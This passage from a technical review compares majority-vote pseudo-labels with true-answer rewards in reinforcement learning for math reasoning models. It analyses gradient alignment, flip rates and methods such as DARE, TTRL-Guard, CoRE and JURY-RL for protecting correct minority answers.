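Lin and colleagues use the *flip rate*, the share of questions whose voted answer changes from one step to the next, to see when the losses happen. When Llama trained on AMC, the flip rate rose sharply at first, while the correct answer was still winning the vote on more than 31% of the questions. Then the voted answers settled, and many were wrong. On MATH-500, 41.1% of Llama's runs were correct while the flip rate was high, and 3.3% were correct after it had fallen.

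They call the early period, in which a correct answer can still win, the *correct-answer extinction window*. It lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and closed sooner on the AIME questions. The window closes because of the tipping point described earlier, where each win for a wrong answer makes its next win more likely.

On the MATH-500 questions that Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none in the final third. Some of that decline is a selection effect, because Lin and colleagues chose these questions by their final outcome. Questions that became degraded at any point in training rarely recovered, which is better evidence that the loss is lasting.

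A trainer can compute the flip rate without knowing the true answers, but the rate doesn't show whether the model is settling on a right or a wrong answer. Some flips are chance errors, which Wang and colleagues separate from wrong majorities. If an unchanging model splits 60 to 40 between two answers, and each vote uses 65 runs, the voted answer still changes between about 10% of consecutive votes. A falling flip rate therefore means the leading answer has increased its lead, which also happens when training is going well.

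### Comparing the updates

Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed copy of the gradient for every run. A different reward only changes the weight of each gradient, so they could calculate the update that any reward, including one based on votes or true answers, would have produced from the same runs. Only questions where the majority was wrong can make the update from votes differ from the update from true answers.

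They compare directions with the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two updates based on true answers don't have a cosine of 1 if they come from different questions, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions at random into halves $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal B$ and calculate three cosines:

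$$X=\cos(G_{\text{vote}}^{\mathcal A},G_{\text{true}}^{\mathcal B}),\qquad Y=\cos(G_{\text{true}}^{\mathcal A},G_{\text{true}}^{\mathcal B}),\qquad Z=\cos(G_{\text{vote}}^{\mathcal A},G_{\text{vote}}^{\mathcal B})$$

Here $G$ is the update from one half. $Y$ is a realistic ceiling, since it measures how well true answers agree with themselves. To estimate the cosine for an unlimited number of questions, they calculate

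$$c_\infty=\frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

Each half's update is an average direction plus noise from its particular questions. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so on average it adds nothing to the dot product of the two updates. But it makes both updates longer, which lowers their cosine. The same lengthening affects $Y$ and $Z$, so it cancels in the ratio. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the ratio is $0.834/\sqrt{0.842\times0.831} = 0.997$.

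| Model, before training | True vs true ($Y$) | Vote vs true ($X$) | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

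The corrected cosine is close to 1 for all five models. Sampling error can push an estimate above 1. The estimates are less precise for the Llama models, whose intervals are consistent with an angle of about 20 degrees.

In any actual batch, the two updates still differ. Wilson and colleagues divide the vote update into a part along the true-answer update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}}+E_\perp,\qquad R_\perp=\frac{\lVert E_\perp\rVert}{\lVert G_{\text{true}}\rVert}$$

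The *shrinkage* $\beta$ is the fraction of the true-answer update that is missing from the vote-based update, and it acts much like a lower learning rate. The *misdirection* $R_\perp$ is the size of the vote-based update's perpendicular component relative to the true-answer update. For Qwen3-4B-Base before training, shrinkage was −0.055 and misdirection was 0.43, which puts the two updates about 22 degrees apart.

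These figures leave out the 92 of the batch's 256 questions where all runs were right or all were wrong. Rewards based on true answers produce no update on those questions, though rewards based on votes often do. Including these questions raised misdirection to 0.75 and left the corrected cosine at 0.985. It also raised the component along the true-answer update from about 1.06 to 1.44 times that update's length. So even questions the model never solved moved it partly in the right direction.

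One likely reason is that a third of the runs had no readable answer at the start of training and earned 0 under either reward. Some of the shared direction may therefore come from learning to finish and state an answer. Wilson and colleagues don't measure how much of the agreement comes from this.

### Why errors on different questions cancel

For $B$ vectors of typical length $s$ and average alignment $\rho$,

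$$\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{B}v_i\Big\rVert^2=B\,s^2\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big)$$

A hundred errors of length 1 add up to a length of 10 if their directions are unrelated ($\rho=0$), but to 100 if they all point the same way ($\rho=1$). The useful signal grows faster than unrelated errors if it has some shared direction. So however many labels are wrong, they misdirect a large batch only if their errors share a direction. This is what Wilson and colleagues mean by *error coherence*.

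For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment of the true-answer gradients was 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.0066 on the others. For the errors introduced by voting, it was 0.0004 and 0.0002 respectively, about the same as for a random reward. At an alignment of 0.022, the shared part of the signal overtakes the question-specific part at about 45 questions, whereas for the errors, at 0.0004, it would take about 2,500 wrongly labelled questions.

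Independent random errors are the simplest case. If a trainer flips each reward $r$ with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r+\varepsilon(1-r)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,r+\varepsilon$$

Subtracting the group mean removes the final $\varepsilon$ and leaves the original update multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. Flipping 20% of the rewards therefore shrinks the average update by 40% without changing its direction.

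Wilson and colleagues compared this with flipping the same share by a rule. They marked the longest correct runs as wrong and the shortest wrong runs as correct, so the errors favoured short runs on every question. The results are for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Rewards that are wrong | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Flips by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
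| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Answer of one randomly chosen run | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Answer with the most total confidence | 23.3% | 0.975 |

The last two rewards fall slightly short because they favour popular or confident answers on every question. The majority vote favours a wrong answer only when the majority is wrong, and these errors differ from question to question.

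Complete training runs partly support the formula for random flips. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards on 40% of the questions were flipped, and to 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards flipped, although by the formula 40% of the update should remain.

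In another experiment covered by the review, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping every reward on up to 15% of the questions lowered it by less than 2 points. The formula predicts the opposite order. The group baseline may explain the discrepancy. If all 16 runs on a question are wrong, flipping every reward leaves the rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from them, but flipping one reward gives a single wrong run a large positive advantage.

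Random label errors can also be milder than voting errors. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) separates wrong labels that the model's runs can produce from those they can't. If no run matches a wrong label, every run gets 0 and the model doesn't change. A wrong voted answer always matches at least one run, so training can reward a mistake. The wrong labels in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues were also answers the model could produce. The Llama model's training reward on mathematics stayed nearly the same however many labels were wrong, which suggests the model was learning the mistakes.

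### From one update to a training run

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 26 steps, once on votes and once on true answers, with the same 256 questions in each step. The errors stayed unaligned across questions. By step 20, misdirection had fallen to 0.24 and the two updates were 14 degrees apart. The two updates agreed less at step 10, with a cosine of 0.81, but updates from true answers also agreed poorly with one another at that step. Wilson and colleagues have no explanation for this.

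In the first batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority and at least one correct run. The vote update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them, because the gradients from the other questions in the batch outweighed the gradient from the wrong label. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

That figure understates the importance of a question's own label, because the measure grows with the square of the change. A share of 0.09%, the lowest that Wilson and colleagues found, corresponds to about 3% of the size of the step. This is still small, but its effect could build up over many visits to the same question.

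Training can also correct wrong majorities on questions outside the training set. Wilson and colleagues tested the model on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, drawing 64 runs for each. Before training, 66 problems had a wrong majority, and after 20 steps 13 of these (20%) had a correct one. Between two separate sets of runs from the same trained model, only 7% of wrong majorities became correct, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the corrections. Only 3 of the 68 majorities that were correct before training became wrong.

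However, training on true answers still gave a better final model. On all of MATH-500, after 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-run vote was

- 0.747 before training,
- 0.772 after training on votes,
- 0.845 after training on true answers.

Single-run accuracy rose by 0.237 after training on votes and by 0.262 after training on true answers. Training on votes therefore achieved about 90% of the gain from true answers for a single run, but only about a quarter of it for a 64-run vote. It mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more often, which helps a single run much more than a vote that would have found that answer anyway.

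Larger batches don't seem to close the gap between training on votes and training on true answers. On the hardest problems after ten steps, the 64-run vote scored 0.545 when training used votes as labels and twice as many questions per step, and 0.582 when it used true answers. The uncertainty is too large to say exactly how large the difference is.

Part of the gap may come from errors that add up over time. Vote errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.400 for the true-answer updates and 0.001 for a random reward. The vote errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have ($p=0.005$). If this alignment stayed the same, the shared part of the errors would match the unrelated part after about 34 steps, which is more steps than the experiment ran. The true-answer signal would still grow faster, so this alone doesn't predict a collapse.

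The gap between the average vote reward and the model's true accuracy also grew from 0.09 to 0.15 when the model trained on votes, but stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 when it trained on true answers. So some wrong majorities were getting stronger while the average update remained close to the right direction. This is a mild form of the process Lin and colleagues describe.

Wilson and colleagues also applied labels from the frozen starting model to the runs at step 20. These labels were right on 33% of the questions, compared with 35% for current votes. But they delivered only 63% of the true-answer update, compared with 98% for current votes, and had slightly more misdirection. This result covers a single update. Fixed labels kept training stable in the longer experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, so they may still be safer over hundreds of steps, even if they deliver less of the true-answer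 update at each step.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two experiments used the same kind of reward under very different conditions.

| | Lin and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 30 to 500, each seen 30 or 60 times | 6,656 out of 29,000, each seen once |
| Questions per step | 8 | 256 |
| Questions per update | 1 | 128 |
| Length of training | about 1,900 steps on MATH-500 | 26 steps |
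| Models trained | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Main measurement | accuracy on each training question | direction of the whole update |

A model can lose correct answers on its training questions while improving on other benchmarks. In one run by He and colleagues, the votes used as labels were right on only one or two of the 32 training questions in the early steps, and on none after 100 steps. The model agreed with itself more and more on the wrong answers, yet it improved on AIME 2024 and AMC.

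Lin and colleagues tested the effect of model strength by applying the same method to three models. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B had almost no degraded questions. Wilson and colleagues trained only the base version of that model, so the two studies barely conflict on similar models. Most of the disagreement comes from Llama-3.2-3B, which Wilson and colleagues measured but didn't train.

Strength here means more than size, since Qwen3-1.7B remained stable for longer than Qwen3-4B in tests by He and colleagues. The Llama and Qwen models also learned different things before this training, and the experiments don't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of general ability.

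**Questions per update.** A question's own gradient accounted for 30% of the change in Llama-3.2-3B's output on that question when the batch had eight questions, and 0.8% when it had 64. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal exceeds the question-specific part at about 66 questions for this model and 37 for Qwen3-4B-Base. Lin and colleagues used far fewer questions per batch, so a wrong label had much more influence on its own question.

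The measurements of influence are direct, but the link to lost answers is an inference. In the closest test, He and colleagues divided each batch of 64 questions into updates of different sizes. Training collapsed within 20 steps when each update used one question, and was most stable when each used all 64. They attribute the collapse to outdated rewards, because the model had changed by the time the trainer reached the later questions. Smaller updates also give errors from different questions less chance to cancel, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

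**Revisiting the same questions.** Wilson and colleagues suggest that errors may build up when a model sees the same questions repeatedly, but they didn't test this. The formula for adding vectors shows how it could happen. If every visit to a question pushes the model in the same direction, another pass through the data adds no new errors that could cancel the old ones. With a signal alignment of 0.022, cancellation reduces the relative size of unaligned errors by 22% for 30 questions, 71% for 500 and 92% for 6,656, however many passes the model makes.

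When He and colleagues compared small training sets with large ones, they measured general collapse, not lost answers. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 questions had moved only about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512. Repetition may therefore entrench wrong answers on the training questions while doing little harm elsewhere. Nobody has yet counted lost answers with and without repetition to test whether it entrenches wrong answers.

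Several experiments show that the damage can appear late. Besides the collapses described in the previous section, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports signs of collapse on AIME after 400 steps with wrong labels, while training on clean labels continued to improve the model. Those wrong labels didn't come from votes, however. Wilson and colleagues stopped after 26 steps, and their model's outputs had become much less predictable after step 15. No one has measured the cosine between the vote and true-answer updates through a collapse, so it is only an inference that the two would eventually separate.

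The studies disagree partly because they define what they count differently, and explaining this part of the disagreement needs no further experiment. An update can improve results on most questions and still worsen them on some, as happened with 18% of the wrong-majority questions in Wilson and colleagues' first batch. Lin and colleagues' categories include such losses but leave out most improvements on questions the model could already sometimes solve.

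An experiment could separate the effect of batch size from that of repetition by training Llama-3.2-3B on votes with 8 and with 128 questions per update, running each batch size once with fresh questions and once with repeated ones. It would need to measure both the update direction and the accuracy on each question, with equal thresholds for gains and losses.

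## Tests of ways to protect a correct minority

Several recent methods try to prevent the losses described in the previous section by preserving correct answers that are outvoted. Nearly all use GRPO, which scales rewards so that the size of the gap between two reward values has no effect, as with the winner bonus. With the votes A, A, A, B, B, each A run gets +0.82 and each B run gets −1.22 whenever A has the higher reward. When B has the higher reward, each A run gets −0.82 and each B run gets +1.22. A method therefore has to reward the B runs more than the A runs to help them.

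### Softer use of the vote

DARE, the method in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, pays every answer something. It counts the votes $n(a)$ for each answer among $k$ runs and measures the average entropy $u(a)$ of the runs that gave it, which is high when the model was undecided about the next token. The reward is

$$r(a)=\hat p(a)+\alpha\Big(1-\frac{n(a)}{k}\Big)\big(1-u(a)\big),\qquad \hat p(a)=\frac{n(a)/u(a)}{\sum_b n(b)/u(b)}$$

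The first term in DARE is a vote share that favours confident answers. The second is a bonus for rare but confident answers, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. DARE also drops answers whose share is very small.

If the model is equally confident in both answers of the five-run example, the first term is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The bonus can't close that 0.2 gap, so A stays ahead and GRPO produces the same advantages as a plain vote, +0.82 and −1.22. B can move ahead only if its runs are more confident than A's. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, measured the entropy of runs from Qwen2.5-3B. On AIME 2024, correct runs averaged 0.208 and incorrect ones 0.288. With those values, B moves ahead once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.21. On MATH-500 the averages were closer, at 0.245 and 0.272, and $\alpha$ would have to exceed 0.92. Runs that make a popular mistake are probably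 more confident than the average incorrect run, which would raise both thresholds.

On five benchmarks, DARE raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 39.6% with TTRL to 42.2%, and that of Qwen3-1.7B from 46.6% to 48.6%. (These averages are calculated from the individual scores. The averages printed in the paper are two points higher.) The largest gain was on AIME 2024, from 15.8% to 19.8%, which is about one question out of 30. The softer vote share alone raised that score only to 16.6%. Adding only the bonus gave 17.2%, and adding only the removal of rare answers gave 17.5%.

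Lin and colleagues propose TTRL-Guard, which reacts to the flip rate of each question, meaning how often its voted answer has changed over the last five steps. It has three parts:

- **Reward scaling** gives less weight to questions whose voted answer keeps changing.
- **Minority rewards** pay a small amount to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes, while the flip rate is above 0.3.
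- **Skipped updates** leave out a question 70% of the time if its voted answer was once contested and now has a steady majority.

Scaling and skipping can slow the damage but can't reverse it, because neither makes a B run's advantage positive. Lin and colleagues' scaling formula multiplies the update by one minus half the flip rate, so updates regain their full weight once the answer has settled. Their description says the opposite, that scaling reduces the weight of updates as the flip rate declines.

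The minority reward pushes toward B, but it makes up at most 30% of the update. If GRPO rescales the two rewards separately, each B run gets $0.7\times(-1.22)+0.3\times1.22=-0.49$, which is still a penalty, though 60% smaller than before. A larger share would help more here, but in Lin and colleagues' tests, going above 30% lowered accuracy because the reward also goes to popular wrong answers.

All three parts improved average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

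| Model | TTRL | Reward scaling | Minority rewards | Skipped updates | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.1 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 26.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.3 | 44.6 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6 | 58.6 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 59.7 |

Two-thirds of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B came from the 30 questions of AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 15.6% to 24.1%. On MATH-500, the share of questions on which Llama lost accuracy fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, but single-run accuracy rose only from 52.1% to 57.3%. The share of questions it got wrong throughout barely changed, from 36.4% to 35.2%. So the method seems to preserve answers the model already had and to do little for questions that start with a wrong majority.

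The method cut training time per step by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B, because it skips some updates, but raised it by 4% for Llama. Lin and colleagues say the method works best when the model starts out right 30% to 70% of the time, and that its settings may need tuning for each dataset.

In a third approach, *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) links each pair of runs that gave the same answer. A link is stronger if the two runs use similar wording in their reasoning and if the model was confident in both. The method starts with equal weight on all runs and repeatedly shifts weight toward runs with strong links until it settles on one group, whose answer becomes the label.

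Larger groups have a head start because each member has more links. If confidence is equal and the links within the two groups have strengths $c_A$ and $c_B$, B wins only if

$$\frac{c_B}{c_A}>\frac{n_A-1}{n_B-1}$$

In the five-run example, B wins only if its links are more than twice as strong as A's. With the settings Mehrish and Vascon use, similarity can vary a link's strength only between 0.55 and 1, a ratio of 1.82, so similar reasoning alone cannot make B win. Higher confidence can, if the links are otherwise equal and B's tokens have an average log-probability at least 0.17 higher than A's. The gap Mehrish and Vascon observed is large enough, and both B runs would get +1.22. But the rule would also let a wrong minority win if it were that much more confident.

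Mehrish and Vascon trained seven models on six benchmarks with three random seeds each. CoRE improved on the untrained model by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for the plain vote. It beat the vote in 27 of the 42 combinations, tied in two and lost in 13. On the harder problems from MATH-500, where a correct minority is more likely, it beat the vote in 13 of 14 cases. On the full MATH-500, it did worse than the vote with six of the seven models. They attribute the exceptions mainly to models that are too weak or too strong for the method to matter, but Qwen3-8B lost 1.7 points on MATH-500, which is more than the variation of at most 0.3 points between seeds.

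### Refusing to trust a weak majority

The method of Yan and colleagues gives the leading answer a positive label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. It gives an answer a negative label, marking it as wrong, if the answer has less than 12.5% of the votes and its runs have at least average entropy. The reward is $p$ for a positive label, $p-0.125$ for a negative one and 0 otherwise, where $p$ is the answer's vote share. The method then subtracts a tenth of the amount by which the answer's entropy exceeds the average.

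These thresholds don't help in the five-run example, because A has 60% of the votes and leads by 20 points, so it passes both. The A runs get rewards of about 0.6 and the B runs about 0, which GRPO again converts to advantages of +0.82 and −1.22.

The method is useful when votes are scattered. In the earlier example of 32 runs, four gave the wrong leading answer, two gave the correct answer and 26 gave other wrong answers, which are assumed here to be all different. The leader has 12.5% of the votes, so it gets no positive label. If 16 of the single answers have high entropy, each gets a reward of about −0.094 and the other runs get about zero. Subtracting the mean then gives the two correct runs a positive advantage, as long as their entropy is below average. The four runs with the leading answer and the ten remaining wrong runs also get a positive advantage, so the model mostly learns which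 answers to avoid.

Yan and colleagues compared the method with TTRL using 32 votes per question, of which 16 entered the update:

| Model and method | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, TTRL | 2.6 | 39.4 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, selective labels | 8.4 | 41.5 | 68.2 | 29.5 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TTRL | 16.8 | 65.7 | 85.7 | 14.5 | 25.5 |
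| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, selective labels | 26.9 | 66.9 | 85.6 | 41.6 | 25.4 |

The 7B model's average gain of 7.7 points comes mostly from Minerva, a set of science problems on which TTRL became unstable. Without Minerva, the average gain is 2.8 points.

The negative labels seem essential. Without them, the 3B model scored 1.2% on AIME 2025, below its untrained score of 1.9%. Removing the strict test for positive labels gave a score of 3.9%, but made almost no difference on the easier AMC questions. There is also some evidence that the method preserves more alternative answers. After training on AIME 2025 with this method, the chance that at least one of 16 runs solved an AMC question was 60.2%, compared with 54.2% after TTRL and 67.5% before training.

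A method can also refuse to label too often. The 3B model did worse with this method than with TTRL on Minerva, where it lacks some of the physics knowledge and where rounding splits correct answers into several different numbers. Few answers reach the threshold, so the model gets little positive feedback. By the paper's formulas, the method also still favors one answer when none gets a label. If three answers each have about a third of the votes, their rewards differ only by the small entropy term, and GRPO then scales that difference up to full strength, so the most confident answer gets the credit.

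### Other wordings, other models and judges

Chen and colleagues compared several sources of additional evidence from outside the vote while testing JURY-RL. They trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems with eight runs per problem and averaged accuracy over nine benchmarks, including some on programming and general knowledge.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
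|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Vote on a rephrased question | 34.7 | 30.5 | 41.3 |
| Judgement by a 72B model | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Answer from the 72B model | 35.1 | 32.0 | 41.8 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

For the second row, they used Co-rewarding, in which the model votes on both the original question and a paraphrase, and the winning answer to each becomes the label for the other. Self-Harmony, another method from 2025, also uses paraphrased questions. In the five-run example, the B runs get +1.22 if B wins the vote on the paraphrase. But if the model answers B 40% of the time under either wording, B wins only 32% of five-run votes on the paraphrase, the same as on the original. Rephrasing helps only when the mistake depends on the wording. Co-rewarding clearly improved one of the three models in this test, and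 Chen and colleagues expect that shortcuts can eventually spread to the paraphrases too.

A different model may not make the same mistake. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had independently trained models each solve a question once, then took a vote. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated runs of one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. On AIME 2024, 32 runs of one model gave a voted accuracy of 43.3%, while one run from each of four models gave 70.0%. Differences in strength between the models could explain part of that gap, but separate models still did 12.5 to 16.7 points better in comparisons that matched the models' accuracy and the number of votes.

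By Liu's formula, four models that are each right 60% of the time all fail on 2.6% of questions if their errors are independent, on 18% if the errors have a correlation of 0.47, and on 26% if the correlation is 0.68. A joint failure does the most harm when the models give the same wrong answer. Four models did so on 0.4% of MATH-500 questions, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. Some of the GPQA errors came from conventions that all the models shared, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit.

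Liu also used the panel's answers as training labels for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning each model only on the runs that matched the label. Training on these labels produced most of the improvement that training on true answers did. Unlike GRPO, this method leaves out runs with other answers instead of penalising them, so a wrong label does less direct harm to a correct minority.

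Chen and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. For all three trained models, using a single answer from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the label worked better than using the trained model's own vote. Using the same 72B model to judge the runs worked less well. On the training set, 24% of the answers it approved were wrong.

The vision-language method by Esmaeilkhani and Latecki combines a judge with the vote by adding the judge's score to the logarithm of each answer's vote share. If three runs give the popular answer A and two give the correct answer B, the B runs gain when the judge's odds for B are more than 1.5 times its odds for A. The B runs lose if the judge finds both answers equally plausible.

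### Checking the winner by proof

JURY-RL uses the strictest outside evidence. It translates the question and the winning answer into a formal statement, then searches for a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If it finds one, the runs that gave the winning answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

If it finds none, the method uses a fallback reward called ResZero. Let $v$ be the winner's share of the votes, and let $z_i$ be the share of the other losing runs that gave the same answer as losing run $i$. With $\bar z$ for the average of these values,

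$$r_i=\begin{cases}cv^2-cv & \text{if run } i \text{ gave the winning answer}\\[2pt] cv^2+v(z_i-\bar z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Chen and colleagues set $c=0.01$. In the five-run example with B correct, the check should reject A. Both B runs have $z_i=1$, so they receive 0.0036 each, and the A runs receive −0.0024 each. GRPO rescales these small amounts to +1.22 and −0.82, so the correct minority gains as much as it would from individual scoring.

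The result is less favourable when the losing runs disagree with one another. Suppose eight runs split four for A, three for B and one for C, and the check rejects A. The rescaled advantages are −0.02 for each A run, +0.84 for each B run and −2.42 for the C run. The rejected majority gets almost no penalty. The fallback is in effect a second vote among the losing runs, so it protects a correct answer in second place but strongly penalises a correct answer that only one run produced.

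The check can also fail when the winner is correct. On the training set, it rejected 12% of correct answers. Failures to translate a question can reward wrong runs, although Chen and colleagues call these failures "conservative" because they never reward an unproven winner. If A is correct in the five-run example and the translation fails, the three correct runs get −0.82 and the two wrong ones get +1.22. The translator succeeded on 95.4% of MATH-500 questions but only 66.7% of AIME 2025 questions, so this risk is greatest on hard problems. The check also accepts some wrong answers. Of the answers it accepted, 15.5% were wrong, because a valid proof of a mistranslated statement doesn't establish the answer to the original question.

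Despite these errors, JURY-RL did about as well as training on true answers (see the table above). It also kept more variety. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the chance that at least one of several runs was right, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, was 59.4% after JURY-RL, 52.5% after training on votes and 55.4% after training on true answers.

To find out how much of this came from the fallback, Chen and colleagues tried other rewards for winners without a proof:

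| Reward after a failed check | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Nothing | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| A randomly chosen answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| The winner anyway | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

The last row shows how uncertain these comparisons are. By Chen and colleagues' own formulas, rewarding the winner whether or not the check succeeds is the same as plain majority voting, because the check no longer affects any reward. Yet majority voting scored 32.6%, 30.9% and 41.4% in the same experiment, up to seven points more than the last row. The difference must therefore have another cause, such as chance or the point at which each training run collapsed, although Chen and colleagues attribute it to rewarding winners that failed the check. ResZero's lead of 0.7 to 1.9 points over giving no reward is small by comparison.

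The check also slowed training at first. With Qwen2.5-7B, it added about 200 seconds to a 100-second training step, while the 72B judge added 80 seconds. The added time falls later in training because the system stores the results for answers it has already checked. The translator and the prover each have 32 billion parameters, far more than the models being trained, so part of the benefit may come from access to a stronger model.

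### Comparing results across papers

The numbers in this section don't give a reliable ranking of the methods. Plain TTRL with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scores 15.8% on AIME 2024 in the DARE experiments and 20.0% in those of Mehrish and Vascon, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points between seeds. The second figure is higher than the 19.8% reported for DARE itself. For their Llama tests, Yan and colleagues took competing methods' scores from other papers, so differences in set-up may explain some of the apparent gain.

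The training conditions also differ. DARE, CoRE, TTRL-Guard and the selective labels mostly train and test on the same questions, usually with 32 or 64 votes each. JURY-RL trains on separate problems with eight votes. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics with short final answers, and much of the rest from multiple-choice questions. Liu extended voting to programs by counting two programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs. When all the programs agreed, they passed 95.2% of separate tests, compared with 52.9% when they didn't. That result concerns agreement between models and doesn't test any of these training rewards.

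Higher accuracy isn't direct evidence that a correct minority survived, and only Lin and colleagues report results for individual questions. A better comparison would run all the methods on the same model with the same votes and seeds, and count how often an initially outvoted correct answer gained or lost probability.

### What one model's votes can't reveal

Suppose a model answers two questions in the same way. On each, 60% of its runs give A and 40% give B, with the same lengths, confidence and similarity of reasoning. A is correct on one question and B on the other. Any reward computed only from these runs must treat both questions alike, so if it protects B on the second, it also promotes the wrong answer on the first. The advantages in the five-run example show the problem:

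| Method | Each A run | Each B run | If A is correct instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | +0.82 | −1.22 | no change |
| DARE, equal confidence | +0.82 | −1.22 | no change |
| TTRL-Guard, largest minority reward | +0.33 | −0.49 | no change |
| CoRE, B much more confident | −0.82 | +1.22 | no change |
| Selective labels | +0.82 | −1.22 | no change |
| Proof check that makes no errors | −0.82 | +1.22 | signs reverse |

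Methods that use confidence or similarity can still help on average if correct runs tend to be more confident or more alike than wrong ones. This tendency varies by model and kind of question, so it has to be checked against true answers. It is least likely to hold when runs share an error, with the model reaching the same wrong answer confidently and by similar reasoning.

An outside check can detect the error but may be unable to correct it. If all five runs answer A and the check rejects A, ResZero gives every run zero and the model learns nothing. At least one run has to find the correct answer before the model can learn it from any of these rewards.
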